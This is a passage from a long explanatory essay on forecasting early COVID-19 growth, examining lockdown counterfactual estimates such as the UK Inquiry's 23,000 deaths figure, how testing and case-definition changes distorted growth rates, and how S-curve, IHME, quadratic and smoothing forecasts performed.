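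For Italy, the estimated growth rate without policy is 45% a day, a doubling time of 1.9 days, whereas the fastest growth that forecasters saw in the Italian totals had a doubling time of about three days. The regression attributes the gap to local measures already in force in late February, but a rate much faster than anybody observed for long is a weak basis for a scenario. The scenario has 49.4 million more Italians infected by 6 April, in a country of 60 million. It assumes that people would go on meeting as usual while four fifths of the population caught the virus within weeks, which no population would do. The study is good evidence that the measures lowered growth, but the 62 million is an upper limit at best, because private caution would have prevented some of those cases anyway.

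### A model that could only bend on certain days

Flaxman and colleagues (2020), at Imperial College London, studied eleven European countries using death counts, which depend less on testing than case counts do. In their model, each day's new infections equal the reproduction number R times the number of people infected earlier, weighted by how infectious those people now are. This total is reduced slightly for immunity. A fixed share of the infected die after a delay of a few weeks. The researchers adjusted R until the model reproduced the daily deaths. They concluded that lockdowns had a large effect and that interventions had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May.

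Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, points out that the model allowed R to change only on days when a government announced a new measure. The statistical method also favoured a few large steps over many small ones. If people had gradually begun to keep their distance a week before lockdown, the model would have had to assign the resulting change in R to one of the official dates. The German change-point study had a milder version of the same problem.

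The 3.1 million estimate also depends on a comparison with a hypothetical Europe where nobody reacted to the virus, as in the no-policy scenario for Italy.

### Staying home without being told

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring American counties at times when only one had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. The drop started before the orders and was larger in counties that had reported more deaths. *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, which reviews this research, also cites a study that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not.

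These comparisons measure the extra effect of a local order, which is smaller than the effect of all government action. On 16 March the US federal government issued distancing guidelines for the whole country, which also reached people in counties without an order. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* makes the related point that households may take a lockdown as a sign of how serious the outbreak is. California issued the first statewide order on 19 March and Arkansas never issued one, but people in Arkansas watched the news from California. If some of them stayed home because of that news, a comparison between the two states would count their reaction as private caution.

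In India, by contrast, the order seems to have mattered a great deal. According to *Associations between COVID-19 Pandemic, Lockdown Measures and Human Mobility*, activity after the national lockdown of late March was 73% lower in shops and leisure venues and 57% lower in workplaces, and the sharp change came one day after the order. *How regulatory orders and public fear affect vehicle mobility under COVID-19* attributes the drop in traffic in cities around the world to both orders and fear. How much each contributed probably varied between countries and with how bad the local outbreak already was.

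The American result is useful to forecasters because, if people stay home more when more of their neighbours die, steep growth makes a slowdown more likely, whatever the government does. This is the second of the mechanisms that Chowell, Viboud and colleagues had simulated before the pandemic. It predicts that steep growth will slow, but not when it will.

### Were infections already falling in the UK?

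Daily deaths in English hospitals peaked on 8 April 2020, about two weeks after the national lockdown. People who died had usually caught the virus about 25 days earlier, so a rough estimate puts the peak of fatal infections in mid-March, before the lockdown. Because the delay varied a lot between patients, Wood combined published studies of the time from infection to death and used them to work backwards from daily deaths to a smooth curve of fatal infections.

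The estimated number of fatal infections in the UK was already falling before the full lockdown of 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, it started to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. Wood also reran the Flaxman model but let R change smoothly on any day, and got the same result for the UK.

A smooth curve cannot drop suddenly, so if infections had collapsed on 24 March, the method might have spread the fall over the days before. Wood considered this and did not think it explained the result. The simulation by the German researchers had also shown that a brief fall in new infections doesn't prove that R is below 1. But Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, estimated R itself and found that it was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown.

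Wood and Wit reached that result by rebuilding a model from Imperial College London that had led to the opposite conclusion. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) had fitted the model, which covers seven English regions, to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys. They found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. In their model, the transmission rate follows straight lines between twelve dates, mostly those of official announcements. The dates include 16, 23 and 25 March, but not 13 March, when people with symptoms began isolating, or 20 March, when schools, pubs and restaurants closed. When Wood and Wit let the rate vary freely over time and corrected two assumed delays, the estimated fall in R came before the lockdown.

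The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the model allows people to change their behaviour between the dates of official measures. People could, so Wood's version seems closer to the truth on this point. But this does not show that private caution mattered more than policy, because the government had asked people on 16 March to avoid pubs and work from home, and had closed the schools by 20 March. An earlier peak suggests that these measures, and perhaps fear, did more to break the trend and the order to stay at home did less.

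*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a later paper by Wood, Wit and five others, accepts that lockdowns suppressed transmission further. It objects to the argument that earlier measures must have failed because cases and deaths were still rising when lockdown began. Because of the detection delay, they would have been rising whether or not those measures had worked.

Johnson (2025), in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, replied that the speed of the decline matters as much as its start. During England's lockdown in early 2021, daily deaths fell by about 28% a week from a peak of 1,328, and 33,773 people died in the next 100 days. If deaths had fallen by only 10% a week, about 65,100 people would have died, although R would still have been below 1. The 10% is an illustration, and vaccination was also reducing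 deaths by then, so the lockdown doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicts that cases will peak can be wrong by a factor of two about how many people die afterwards.

### The 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its second report, published on 20 November 2025, that the UK should have locked down a week earlier. It estimated that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced the number of deaths in England by 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. It also found that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

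The 23,000 comes from the model by Knock and colleagues. They estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave, compared with 25,600 (interval 15,900 to 38,400) if the lockdown had come a week earlier and 132,800 if it had come a week later. By that interval, the earlier lockdown would have meant roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. The earlier version, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), estimated 36,700 deaths, or 15,700 with an earlier lockdown. The estimated reduction therefore rose from 21,000 to 23,000 between versions, although the estimated death toll rose by a third.

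In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected to the claim in the Inquiry's executive summary that modelling had "established" the reduction. It also checked the model's assumptions with Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the study. The scenario behind the 23,000 moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, but the summary presented the number as the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

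The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" was too definitive. According to the main report, the reduction is an estimate, and an earlier lockdown could have led to it. Connah maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence before the Inquiry and had not changed.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of the UK's pandemic modelling, went further, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They argue that the figure mixes the effect of the law with the effect of voluntary changes, and the regulator's letter supports this point. They also argue that the modelling was never peer-reviewed, but the final version appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Science Translational Medicine*.

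The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), cites a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. An average over many countries is weak evidence about one week in an epidemic that had been doubling every three days. He also cites a study that found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. This study is more relevant, but the hardest-hit countries had the most reason to act early, which would hide a benefit.

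Wood and Wit make the most serious objection, which is that the model gives no sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date. A model with many simplifications can fit past data well, but it has to represent the actual causes to show what would have happened under another policy. This one leaves out infections caught in hospital, for example, which at times accounted for a quarter of hospital cases. It also attributes changes in transmission to the measures even if the weather or fear caused them.

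If Wood is right that infections were falling before 23 March, that weakens the 23,000 estimate less than it might seem. The scenario also moves the voluntary measures earlier, so the estimate doesn't depend on the lockdown having caused most of the fall in infections. Anything that stopped growth a week earlier would have saved many lives. At the growth rate of mid-March, moving every change in behaviour a week earlier would cut deaths to about a fifth. The model cuts them only to about half, so its estimate isn't extreme.

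No government could have brought every change in behaviour forward by a week. By 16 March people had seen the pictures from Italian hospitals and a rising number of British deaths. An announcement on 9 March would have reached a less frightened public, and fewer people might have followed the advice. The model assumes they would have behaved just as they did a week later. An earlier response would very probably have saved thousands of lives, but the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

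### Forecasts that people act on

The UK lockdown is probably the best case for the idea that forecasts broke the trend. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its findings (*Module 2 Report*) that by mid-March the governments of the UK had received "clear and compelling advice" that exponential growth would probably cause an unacceptable loss of life. She said no government could have ignored it. Wood and Wit, who are unsympathetic to the lockdown, describe the Imperial team's *Report 9* as a major part of its official justification. But ministers were also hearing that the health service would not cope, and they might have acted without the projections, though perhaps later.

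Forecasts can change an epidemic only through policy or private caution, so they aren't a separate explanation for the broken trend. They may help explain the timing of those responses. Their contribution is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same country without the forecasts.

A warning makes its own forecast wrong only if people respond by infecting each other less. The two Italian researchers who published in *The Lancet* wanted political leaders to find enough staff and intensive care beds. Extra beds don't reduce the number of people who need them, so a country can act on a forecast like that and still leave it accurate.

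A forecast also takes time to affect case numbers. An Italian who read the *Lancet* paper in mid-March and stayed home could not have changed the number of cases on 15 March or the number of patients in intensive care on the 14th, so readers' reactions cannot explain the errors in those two forecasts. Read and colleagues published their forecast for Wuhan the day after the city locked down, and Guzzetta and colleagues published theirs for Lombardy more than two weeks after Italy did, so neither can have prompted the lockdown that made it wrong. Anyone who claims that a forecast failed because people heeded it should be able to name a decision it influenced and show that the decision came early enough to matter.

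*Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain over the whole epidemic if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour, a scenario it called unlikely. Both conditions stopped holding within days, partly because of the report, so the much lower death toll does not show whether the projection was right. A projection that changes its own conditions can work as a warning even if it is useless as a forecast of deaths.

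*Report 9* can still be scored, for example by looking only at dates too early for any reaction to show. The deaths at the end of March mostly came from infections before the report appeared, and when two outside modellers reran the model with the report's settings, they got far too few of those deaths. So the report's short-range error was an underestimate, the opposite of what critics who call it alarmist suggest.

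Another way to test a projection is to find a place where its conditions roughly held. By Wood's account, Swedish policy broadly matched what the Imperial modellers called optimal mitigation, for which they had projected around 40,000 deaths. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of August 2020. Either Swedes were more careful than the policy required or the model was too pessimistic, and either explanation counts against the projection. A third way is to put the measures that people actually took into the model and compare its output with what happened, though this uses information that nobody had at the time.

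A forecast is easier to score than a scenario because it includes a prediction of how people will react. If it misses, it is wrong, even if a beneficial response caused the miss. In 2020, people often confused forecasts with scenarios. Johnston quotes the Inquiry's finding that ministers failed to grasp the difference, and the Chief Medical Officer's evidence that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions".

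A forecaster who expects people to act on a forecast can publish one number for the case where they do and another for the case where they don't. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 new cases a day, the old trend gives 25,400 on day 14, and an effective measure on day 0 gives 6,200. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of such a measure, the weighted average is about 12,000, which is wrong by roughly a factor of two either way. It is more useful to publish 25,400 without the measure, 6,200 with it, and the 70% chance of the measure. Afterwards, anyone can compare the case count with the forecast for the condition that came true, and check the 70% separately against the forecaster's record on other decisions.

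## How do changes in testing and reporting bend the curve?

Confirmed cases can grow faster or slower even while the virus spreads at a steady pace. Health authorities decide whom to test, what counts as a diagnosis and how quickly to report it, and in early 2020 they changed all of these, sometimes within days of each other. A forecaster who doesn't notice these changes may extend a trend that comes from testing and reporting rather than from the spread of the virus.

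### Two growth rates added together

Ignoring delays, confirmed cases equal infections multiplied by the ascertainment rate. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the growth rate of cases is the growth rate of infections plus the growth rate of ascertainment.

Suppose infections double every 6 days, a growth rate of 0.116 a day, and the share of infections that authorities find also doubles every 6 days. Reported cases then grow at a rate of 0.231 a day and double every 3 days. Case counts alone can't distinguish this from a faster epidemic with steady testing. But if authorities start by finding 5% of infections, that share can double only 4.3 times before it reaches 100%, which takes 26 days.

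Suppose the ascertainment rate doubles overnight because a country drops one of its conditions for getting a test. On a log plot, the line jumps up by ln 2 and continues at the same slope. A fit to only the days before the jump, or only the days after it, still gives the true doubling time of 6 days. But a fit to ten days of daily counts with the jump in the middle gives 3.1 days, and a fit to twenty days gives 4.1. The error lasts until the jump drops out of the window. A cut in testing has the opposite effect. If the ascertainment rate halves midway through a ten-day window, a true doubling time of 3 days looks like 5.5.

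Faster reporting also steepens the curve, even if testing finds no additional infections. In Wuhan, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis fell from 20 days early in the epidemic to 3 days in its later stages, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*. If the delay shrinks by half a day every day, each day's reports cover a day and a half of symptom onsets. Reported cases then grow at 1.5 times the rate of infections, so infections that double every 6 days appear to double every 4.

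### Hubei's 15,000 cases in a day

Until 12 February 2020, Hubei counted patients as confirmed cases only after a laboratory test. That day, the province began applying an eight-day-old edition of the national guidelines that let its doctors confirm cases from symptoms and a chest scan, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) lists 14,840 new cases in Hubei for that day, including 13,332 that doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory result. Reported new cases in China as a whole rose from about 2,000 to 15,152 in a day.

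WHO counted 1,820 new laboratory-confirmed cases in China, down from 2,022 in its report the day before. The statistics website Worldometer calculates a steeper fall, of 26%, because its figure for the previous day is higher. Most of the 13,332 patients belonged to earlier days and weeks, but officials entered them all at once. Two days later, China's National Health Commission removed 1,043 duplicates from Hubei's total.

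WHO at first left the new category out, then added it on 17 February, so its total for China rose from 46,550 on 13 February to 70,635 on the 17th. Exponential growth between those two totals would give a doubling time of 6.6 days. Yet the 17 February report lists only 2,051 new cases, and at that pace the total would have taken about a month to double. The jump also appears on a different date in WHO's data than in the Chinese government's data.

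The commission reversed the change on 19 February, according to the University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health. Hubei reported 349 new cases the next day, down from almost 1,700, according to Fortune's *The Chinese province at the heart of the coronavirus outbreak* (2020). The school suggests hospitals may also have been testing some patients less. The epidemic was shrinking by then, but nobody could tell how fast from a one-day drop of 80%.

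Maier and Brockmann could stop their fit before the change, but a forecaster working in late February would have needed the most recent two weeks of data.

### Seven definitions in seven weeks

The Hubei jump was easy to notice because it happened in one day and officials announced it, but earlier changes distorted estimates of the growth rate more. China issued seven versions of its case definition between 15 January and 3 March. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how much each one affected the epidemic curve in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*.

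Under the first version of the case definition, a patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence of the virus. The second version, three days later, accepted an ordinary PCR test and dropped the requirement that antibiotics had failed. The fourth accepted links to other affected areas and required fewer symptoms. Hubei applied the fifth version on 12 February.

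Tsang and colleagues fitted an exponential to cases by date of first symptoms. They allowed the share of infections counted as cases to rise with each new case definition, and the growth rate to change once, when Wuhan locked down. The share rose by a factor of 7.1 from the first version of the definition to the second, 2.8 from the second to the fourth, and 4.2 from the fourth to the fifth, which is more than 80 overall. They estimated that if the fifth version had applied throughout, with enough tests, China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (interval 161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508.

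The correction roughly halves the growth rate before the lockdown.

| Area | Doubling time, uncorrected | Doubling time, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 4.5 days | 8.7 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 3.9 days | 7.0 days |
| Rest of China | 3.6 days | 7.0 days |

R0 falls too, from about 3 to about 2.

The direction of this correction is surely right. In Qingyuan Zhao's daily table, Wuhan's published total went from 62 to 198 on 20 January, two days after the second version of the case definition came in, and from 698 to 1,590 on 28 January, a day after the fourth. Growth from 41 cases on 16 January to 2,639 on 31 January implies a doubling time of 2.5 days, but a good part of that growth came from hospitals catching up on uncounted cases.

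The size of the correction is much less certain, because a case curve doesn't contain enough information to separate the two growth rates. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary estimation of the basic reproduction number of novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, fitted China's counts from 10 to 24 January under six assumptions about how much reporting increased after 17 January, from no increase to an eightfold one. Their estimate of R0 was 5.7 with no increase and 2.2 with an eightfold increase, yet all six versions fitted the data almost equally well. Other estimates of the increase are even larger. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that detection rose from 3.5% to 36.6% around 19 January, and *Estimating the Unreported Number of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Cases in China* estimates that reporting rose 21-fold.

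Evidence from outside China suggests that Tsang and colleagues corrected too much. Qingyuan Zhao studied 46 people who caught the virus in Wuhan but were diagnosed in other countries, so China's case definitions didn't affect who was in the sample. A plain exponential fitted to their estimated infection dates gave a doubling time of 4.6 days. But the sample under-represents late infections, because someone infected on 20 January had only three days to travel before the lockdown, compared with more than two weeks for someone infected on 5 January. Correcting for this shortened the doubling time to 2.7 days. The sample is small, and screening at foreign airports may have become stricter during January, but that effect would have to be very large to turn 7 or 8 days into 2.7. Europe's average doubling time of three days is also hard to reconcile with Tsang's corrected figures. The true doubling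 time in Wuhan was probably shorter than Tsang's 8.7 days, though we can't tell from the raw counts by how much.

### Too few tests

A shortage of tests can completely hide growth in infections. If laboratories can confirm only a fixed number of cases a day, then once daily infections pass that number, the share of infections they confirm falls as fast as infections rise. Daily confirmed cases stay flat, and the cumulative total rises in a straight line on a linear plot.

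That may have happened in Japan, which Bertozzi and colleagues had plotted as a country without exponential growth. Omori, Mizumoto and Chowell (2020), in *Changes in testing rates could mask the novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19) growth*, found that Japan's total case count grew linearly until 5 March, while Italy's grew exponentially throughout. Japan had sharply increased its testing on 4 March. Hospital patients and severe cases showed signs of exponential growth over the period, which suggests a shortage of tests. Omori and colleagues concede that successful containment or spread through scattered clusters could also produce linear growth, and that the hospital figures later became linear too.

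In the United States, testing was scarce at first and caught up during the fastest part of the epidemic. The CDC's first test kits performed badly, so the agency had to do all the testing itself, and initially only people with certain travel histories or contact with a known case qualified. According to Tsang and colleagues, the number of people tested rose from under 300 a day in late February to over 10,000 a day in early March.

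Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, simulated an epidemic in a population of a million. Authorities initially found 10% of cases, and then the testing changed. When the share of cases found rose gradually, the estimate of R0 was too high. When the share changed abruptly, the estimate of the current reproduction number was temporarily off by up to a factor of two. When laboratories tested more uninfected people but found the same share of the infected, the estimates stayed correct.

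They found that the real counts up to 24 March grew at an exponential rate of 0.275 a day, a doubling time of 2.5 days. The share of tests that were positive fell from 20–25% in early March to around 15% in mid-March. They attribute the fall to extra testing capacity that left detection unchanged, and conclude that their estimate of R0 should be unbiased. That seems generous, because capacity and detection are separate settings in the simulation, but a real laboratory that gets ten times as many tests will also find more of the infected. American infections therefore probably grew somewhat more slowly than the counts in the first half of March. After mid-March the share of positive tests rose again, so cases were growing faster than tests.

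The UK, by contrast, decided on 13 March to test only hospital patients. This lowered the share of infections that were detected and meant that cases were counted later, both of which hide growth.

### Figures that change afterwards

Some reporting changes alter data that forecasters have already used. On 29 April 2020 the UK added deaths in care homes to its count. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) noted in their running forecasts from Oxford, *COVID-19 short-term forecasts*, that Johns Hopkins University revised the UK's whole history in its international database, while the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control changed only the latest day in its own, so that series jumped.

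Fitting a trend across a jump in the data gives misleading results. Revising the earlier figures makes the series look smooth, but then it's no longer a fair test of old forecasts. Castle and colleagues warned that their forecasts from before 29 April could not be compared with later outcomes. A forecast of hospital deaths isn't wrong because statisticians later added deaths in care homes. A fair test compares the forecast with the series as it stood when the forecast was published, continued under the old definition if anyone still keeps it.

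Sometimes the authorities publish only a corrected total. In April Wuhan added 1,290 deaths without giving a date for each, so *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* had to assume when they occurred. Spreading them over the days before 20 February gave an R0 of 2.33, and spreading them over the whole epidemic gave 2.20. The assumption made little difference there because R0 depends mostly on the early slope of the curve.

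### Other ways to see growth

Analysts can check a case curve against figures that depend less on testing, but each has its own faults, and most arrive later.

| Check | What can still distort it | Delay after infection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests positive | Who gets tested; unreported negative results | Same as the case count |
| Hospital and intensive care admissions | Full wards; the age of the people infected | About 10 days or more |
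| Deaths | Deaths outside hospital; outbreaks in care homes | About 25 days |
| Random swab surveys | Tiny numbers early on | A few days, plus the time to organise one |
| Random antibody surveys | Show the total, not the speed, unless repeated | Two weeks or more |
| Cases by date of first symptoms | Changes of definition; missing dates | 5 days to symptoms, about three weeks until complete |

The share of tests that are positive is the quickest of these. Cases equal tests multiplied by this share, so the exponential growth rate of cases is the growth rate of tests plus that of the share. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* applies this calculation week by week. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* treats the growth of the share as the growth of infections. That works if each day's tests reach a similar sample of people, but fails if tests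 increase because more people are ill. Suppose everyone with symptoms gets a test and one in five of them has the virus. If infections, cases and tests all double every three days, the share stays at 20% and the formula gives a growth rate of zero. While testing is expanding, the growth of cases is usually too high and the growth of the share too low, so the two give rough upper and lower limits on the growth of infections.

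The share of tests that are positive also depends on laboratories reporting their negative results. Pitzer and colleagues found that California's negative tests rose more than eightfold on 13 March 2020 and fourfold again on 4 April, with no matching rise in cases. A change in reporting delay doesn't show up in the share, because it affects positive and negative results alike. A high share does mean that many infections are going uncounted. In May 2020 WHO advised governments to wait until the share had been at or below 5% for two weeks before relaxing measures, according to *Modeling the positive testing rate of COVID-19 in South Africa*.

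Hospital admissions are the best compromise for tracking an epidemic that doubles every three days, because a patient who can't breathe will usually get a bed and a test whatever the policy for mild cases. But admissions stop tracking infections once the beds run out. Data from a newly built database can also be as misleading as case counts, as the seven-day estimate from England's critical care patients showed.

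Deaths are harder to miss than cases, but they come weeks after infection. If the delay is 25 days and infections double every three days, daily infections are about 320 times higher by the time the deaths occur. Deaths can also grow at a different rate from infections. In Italy they grew faster than cases, and Pellis and colleagues suggest this was because the virus had reached care homes, where people died sooner, or because some hospitals were full.

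A random survey avoids bias from who gets tested, but in early March 2020 it would have found almost nobody. If one person in a thousand is infected, 10,000 swabs find about ten people, and a growth rate based on ten people is nearly worthless. The survey would also have used up tests that hospitals needed. A later method gets more information from each sample by measuring how much virus it contains. When an epidemic is growing, more of the people who test positive caught the virus recently, and they tend to carry more of it. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* uses this pattern to estimate growth from random samples, and tests the method in simulations where the testing policy changes partway through.

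Dating cases by first symptoms corrects for changes in reporting speed, and Omori and colleagues call it the ideal series. It doesn't correct for changes in case definitions, which affected Tsang's curves even though they were already by symptom date. The last two weeks of a symptom-date curve are also always incomplete. In China, the average case took 8.6 days from symptoms to report, and one in twenty took more than 15.7 days. The end of the curve therefore bends downward even while the epidemic is growing, which can be mistaken for a slowdown.

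Timing is another clue to why a curve bends. A lockdown or a change in behaviour takes a week or more to show in the case count and then bends it gradually, whereas a new case definition affects the count on the day officials apply it.

### Was the early exponential only more testing?

If infections are level, more testing can raise the case count only until every infection is found. People who doubted the epidemic in 2020 often said that cases were rising because countries were testing more. Italy's count grew about 40-fold over the 17 days of data used in the *Lancet* forecast. For testing alone to explain that growth, Italy would have had to start by finding at most one infection in forty, and a start at exactly that share would have meant finding all of them by the end.

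John Edmunds suspected a weaker form of this in the British figures, with testing making a six-day doubling time look like three days. The growth in Italian hospital admissions already counts against that, and UK cases kept doubling at the same pace after the country restricted testing. Pellis and colleagues point out that a fall in the share of infections detected can easily make growth look too slow, but testing has to keep expanding to make growth look too fast for weeks. Mass swabbing in a few locked-down Italian towns could have inflated the growth rate for only a few days.

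New York's figures also suggest that infections were growing. *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak* reports that both the number of tests and the share that were positive rose there in early March, with the share reaching more than 70%. If the epidemic had been level, extra tests would have lowered that share. Some of the rise in the share may reflect rationing of tests to the sickest people or, as in California, missing negative results, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Italian wards.

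The doubters had a much better case for China in January, since widening case definitions may account for around half of the measured growth. But the counts also missed most of the epidemic, and even the largest correction Zhao, Lin and colleagues tried left R0 at 2.2, high enough for an epidemic to keep growing until something stopped it.

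## Which methods forecast better through a turning point?

An exponential fitted to past counts keeps growing at the same rate, so forecasters in 2020 tried methods that allowed growth to slow. Some fitted S-curves, which level off at a ceiling, or curves that grow more slowly than an exponential. Others re-estimated the trend every day, averaged several models or published scenarios. Several of these methods were much more accurate than the fixed exponential over a few weeks, but none reliably predicted when growth would change direction.

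### The ceiling of an S-curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the total number of cases C grows at the rate

C′ = rC(1 − C/K).

K is the ceiling. While C is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Daily new cases peak when C reaches half of K, and after that the total levels off.

In a logistic model, the daily growth rate is r(1 − C/K), where r is the initial growth rate, C is the number of cases so far and K is the ceiling. At 1,000 cases, the growth rate is 0.99r if the ceiling is 100,000 and 0.999r if it is 1,000,000. If cases initially double about every three days, r is 0.231 and the two growth rates differ by 0.002 a day. A forecaster who fits a line to the logarithms of a week of daily counts, each off by about 10% at random, gets a slope with a standard error of about 0.019. That is nine times the difference between the two growth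 rates, so the forecaster can't reliably tell from that week which ceiling is right.

| Days later | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9,200 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 20 | 50,600 | 92,300 | 101,600 |
| 30 | 91,200 | 506,000 | 1,024,000 |

After ten days the two S-curves differ by only 8%. After twenty days the gap is obvious, but by then the smaller epidemic has reached half its ceiling, which is its turning point.

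Constance Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* demonstrates the problem with an animation. Crozier picked a random S-curve, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase. It was still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear, and it matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. Crozier's data came from an actual S-curve, an advantage that nobody forecasting COVID-19 had.

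In a real epidemic the ceiling can also move. Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-curve with a long tail, to the early case totals of 28 countries. Their fitted ceiling for India was 0.33% of the population, or about 4.5 million people, but India counted more than twice that many cases by the end of 2020. A ceiling that low can't come from immunity, so it depends on how people behave and can rise when that changes. Megna's S-curve for Italy, fitted after the slowdown began, held up well, but Italy kept its restrictions in place for weeks afterwards.

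A model of transmission has the same difficulty. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro and colleagues fitted one to Spanish data from before the peak, and it gave only a 26% probability that a peak would occur. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The 26% wasn't necessarily wrong, since the tighter rules changed the conditions. But even a fit that included the peak diverged from the data after about two weeks, and its estimate of when cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by around three months.

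### The IHME forecasts

The best-known S-curve forecasts in the United States came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. From March 2020 it forecast deaths and the need for hospital beds and ventilators in every state up to August. State and federal officials used the forecasts widely, according to *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020).

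The first version fitted an S-curve to each state's total deaths, which makes daily deaths rise and fall in a symmetrical bell shape. Most states were far from their peak, so the model took the timing of the peak from a place that had already peaked, at first Wuhan. Like the *Lancet* forecast of Italy's intensive care beds, it assumed in effect that local measures would work about as well as China's.

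*Learning as We Go* (2020) compares the IHME model's forecasts with the daily deaths each state reported. Between 51% and 76% of states had deaths outside the initial model's 95% intervals, when only about 5% should have. Later updates didn't make the central predictions more accurate, and a major revision in early May narrowed the intervals, which then missed more often.

*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) reports that 45.7% of the predictions made for New York State between 24 and 31 March, for one to fourteen days ahead, fell outside the 95% interval. Oddly, the intervals did better seven days ahead than one day ahead. The short-range intervals may have been too narrow to allow for the day-to-day variation in reported deaths.

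Unlike the exponential, the IHME model had a turning point built in, but its forecasts greatly understated the uncertainty about when the turn would come and how many people would die each day around it.

### Growth with the square of time

Blanco and colleagues had more success with a quadratic curve, in which cases grow with the square of time, as they had in the Chinese provinces. The curve's growth rate falls steadily from the start, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess a ceiling.

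They refitted each curve every day from the fifth day of a country's outbreak and projected it forward. From Portugal's first ten days of data, the exponential projected 34 million cases, in a country of 10.3 million people. The quadratic projected 24,957, and Portugal had 23,683 on the target date. In 15 of the 28 countries, at least one exponential projection was more than 10,000 times too high. The quadratic's worst projection was 3.3 times too high.

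The comparison gives the quadratic an advantage, though. The researchers chose the end of each country's early period by eye, looking for a change in the shape of the curve, and they ended these projections no later than the point where the quadratic began to fit badly. Most of the comparison therefore covers the time before the turning point. They also scored forecasts up to 60 days ahead, and in that test the quadratic's 95% interval contained the true total only about half the time at horizons of up to ten days. The exponential was also fairly accurate over ten days, but its forecasts became much worse after that.

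An earlier version, *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data* (Blanco, Stafford and colleagues, 2020), reports that the quadratic was accurate 36 days ahead and the exponential 15, counting any forecast within a factor of two of the actual figure as accurate. Both results can be true because the quadratic's forecasts were usually about right for several weeks, but its intervals were far too narrow.

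A quadratic can't predict a peak either, because the daily new cases it implies never stop rising. Blanco and colleagues say they can detect the end of a wave only when their model stops fitting the data.

### Trends that keep updating

Another approach keeps the exponential but lets its growth rate follow the data. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) used exponential smoothing, a standard business-forecasting method whose name does not refer to exponential growth. After each new count, the method updates its estimates of the current level and the daily growth factor, giving the most weight to recent days. The forecast multiplies the level by the growth factor once for each day ahead.

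They applied this to worldwide confirmed cases, and later published rounds of ten-day forecasts with Neophytos Stylianou as the pandemic spread. They also argued that underestimating a pandemic and doing too little does more harm than being too careful.

Castle and colleagues use a more elaborate version. They slide a window along the data, let an automatic procedure choose straight lines in each window, and average all the lines into one trend. Extending the latest piece of that trend would give wildly fluctuating forecasts, so they feed the trend into a separate forecasting method. They average the forecasts from many settings and several recent starting dates.

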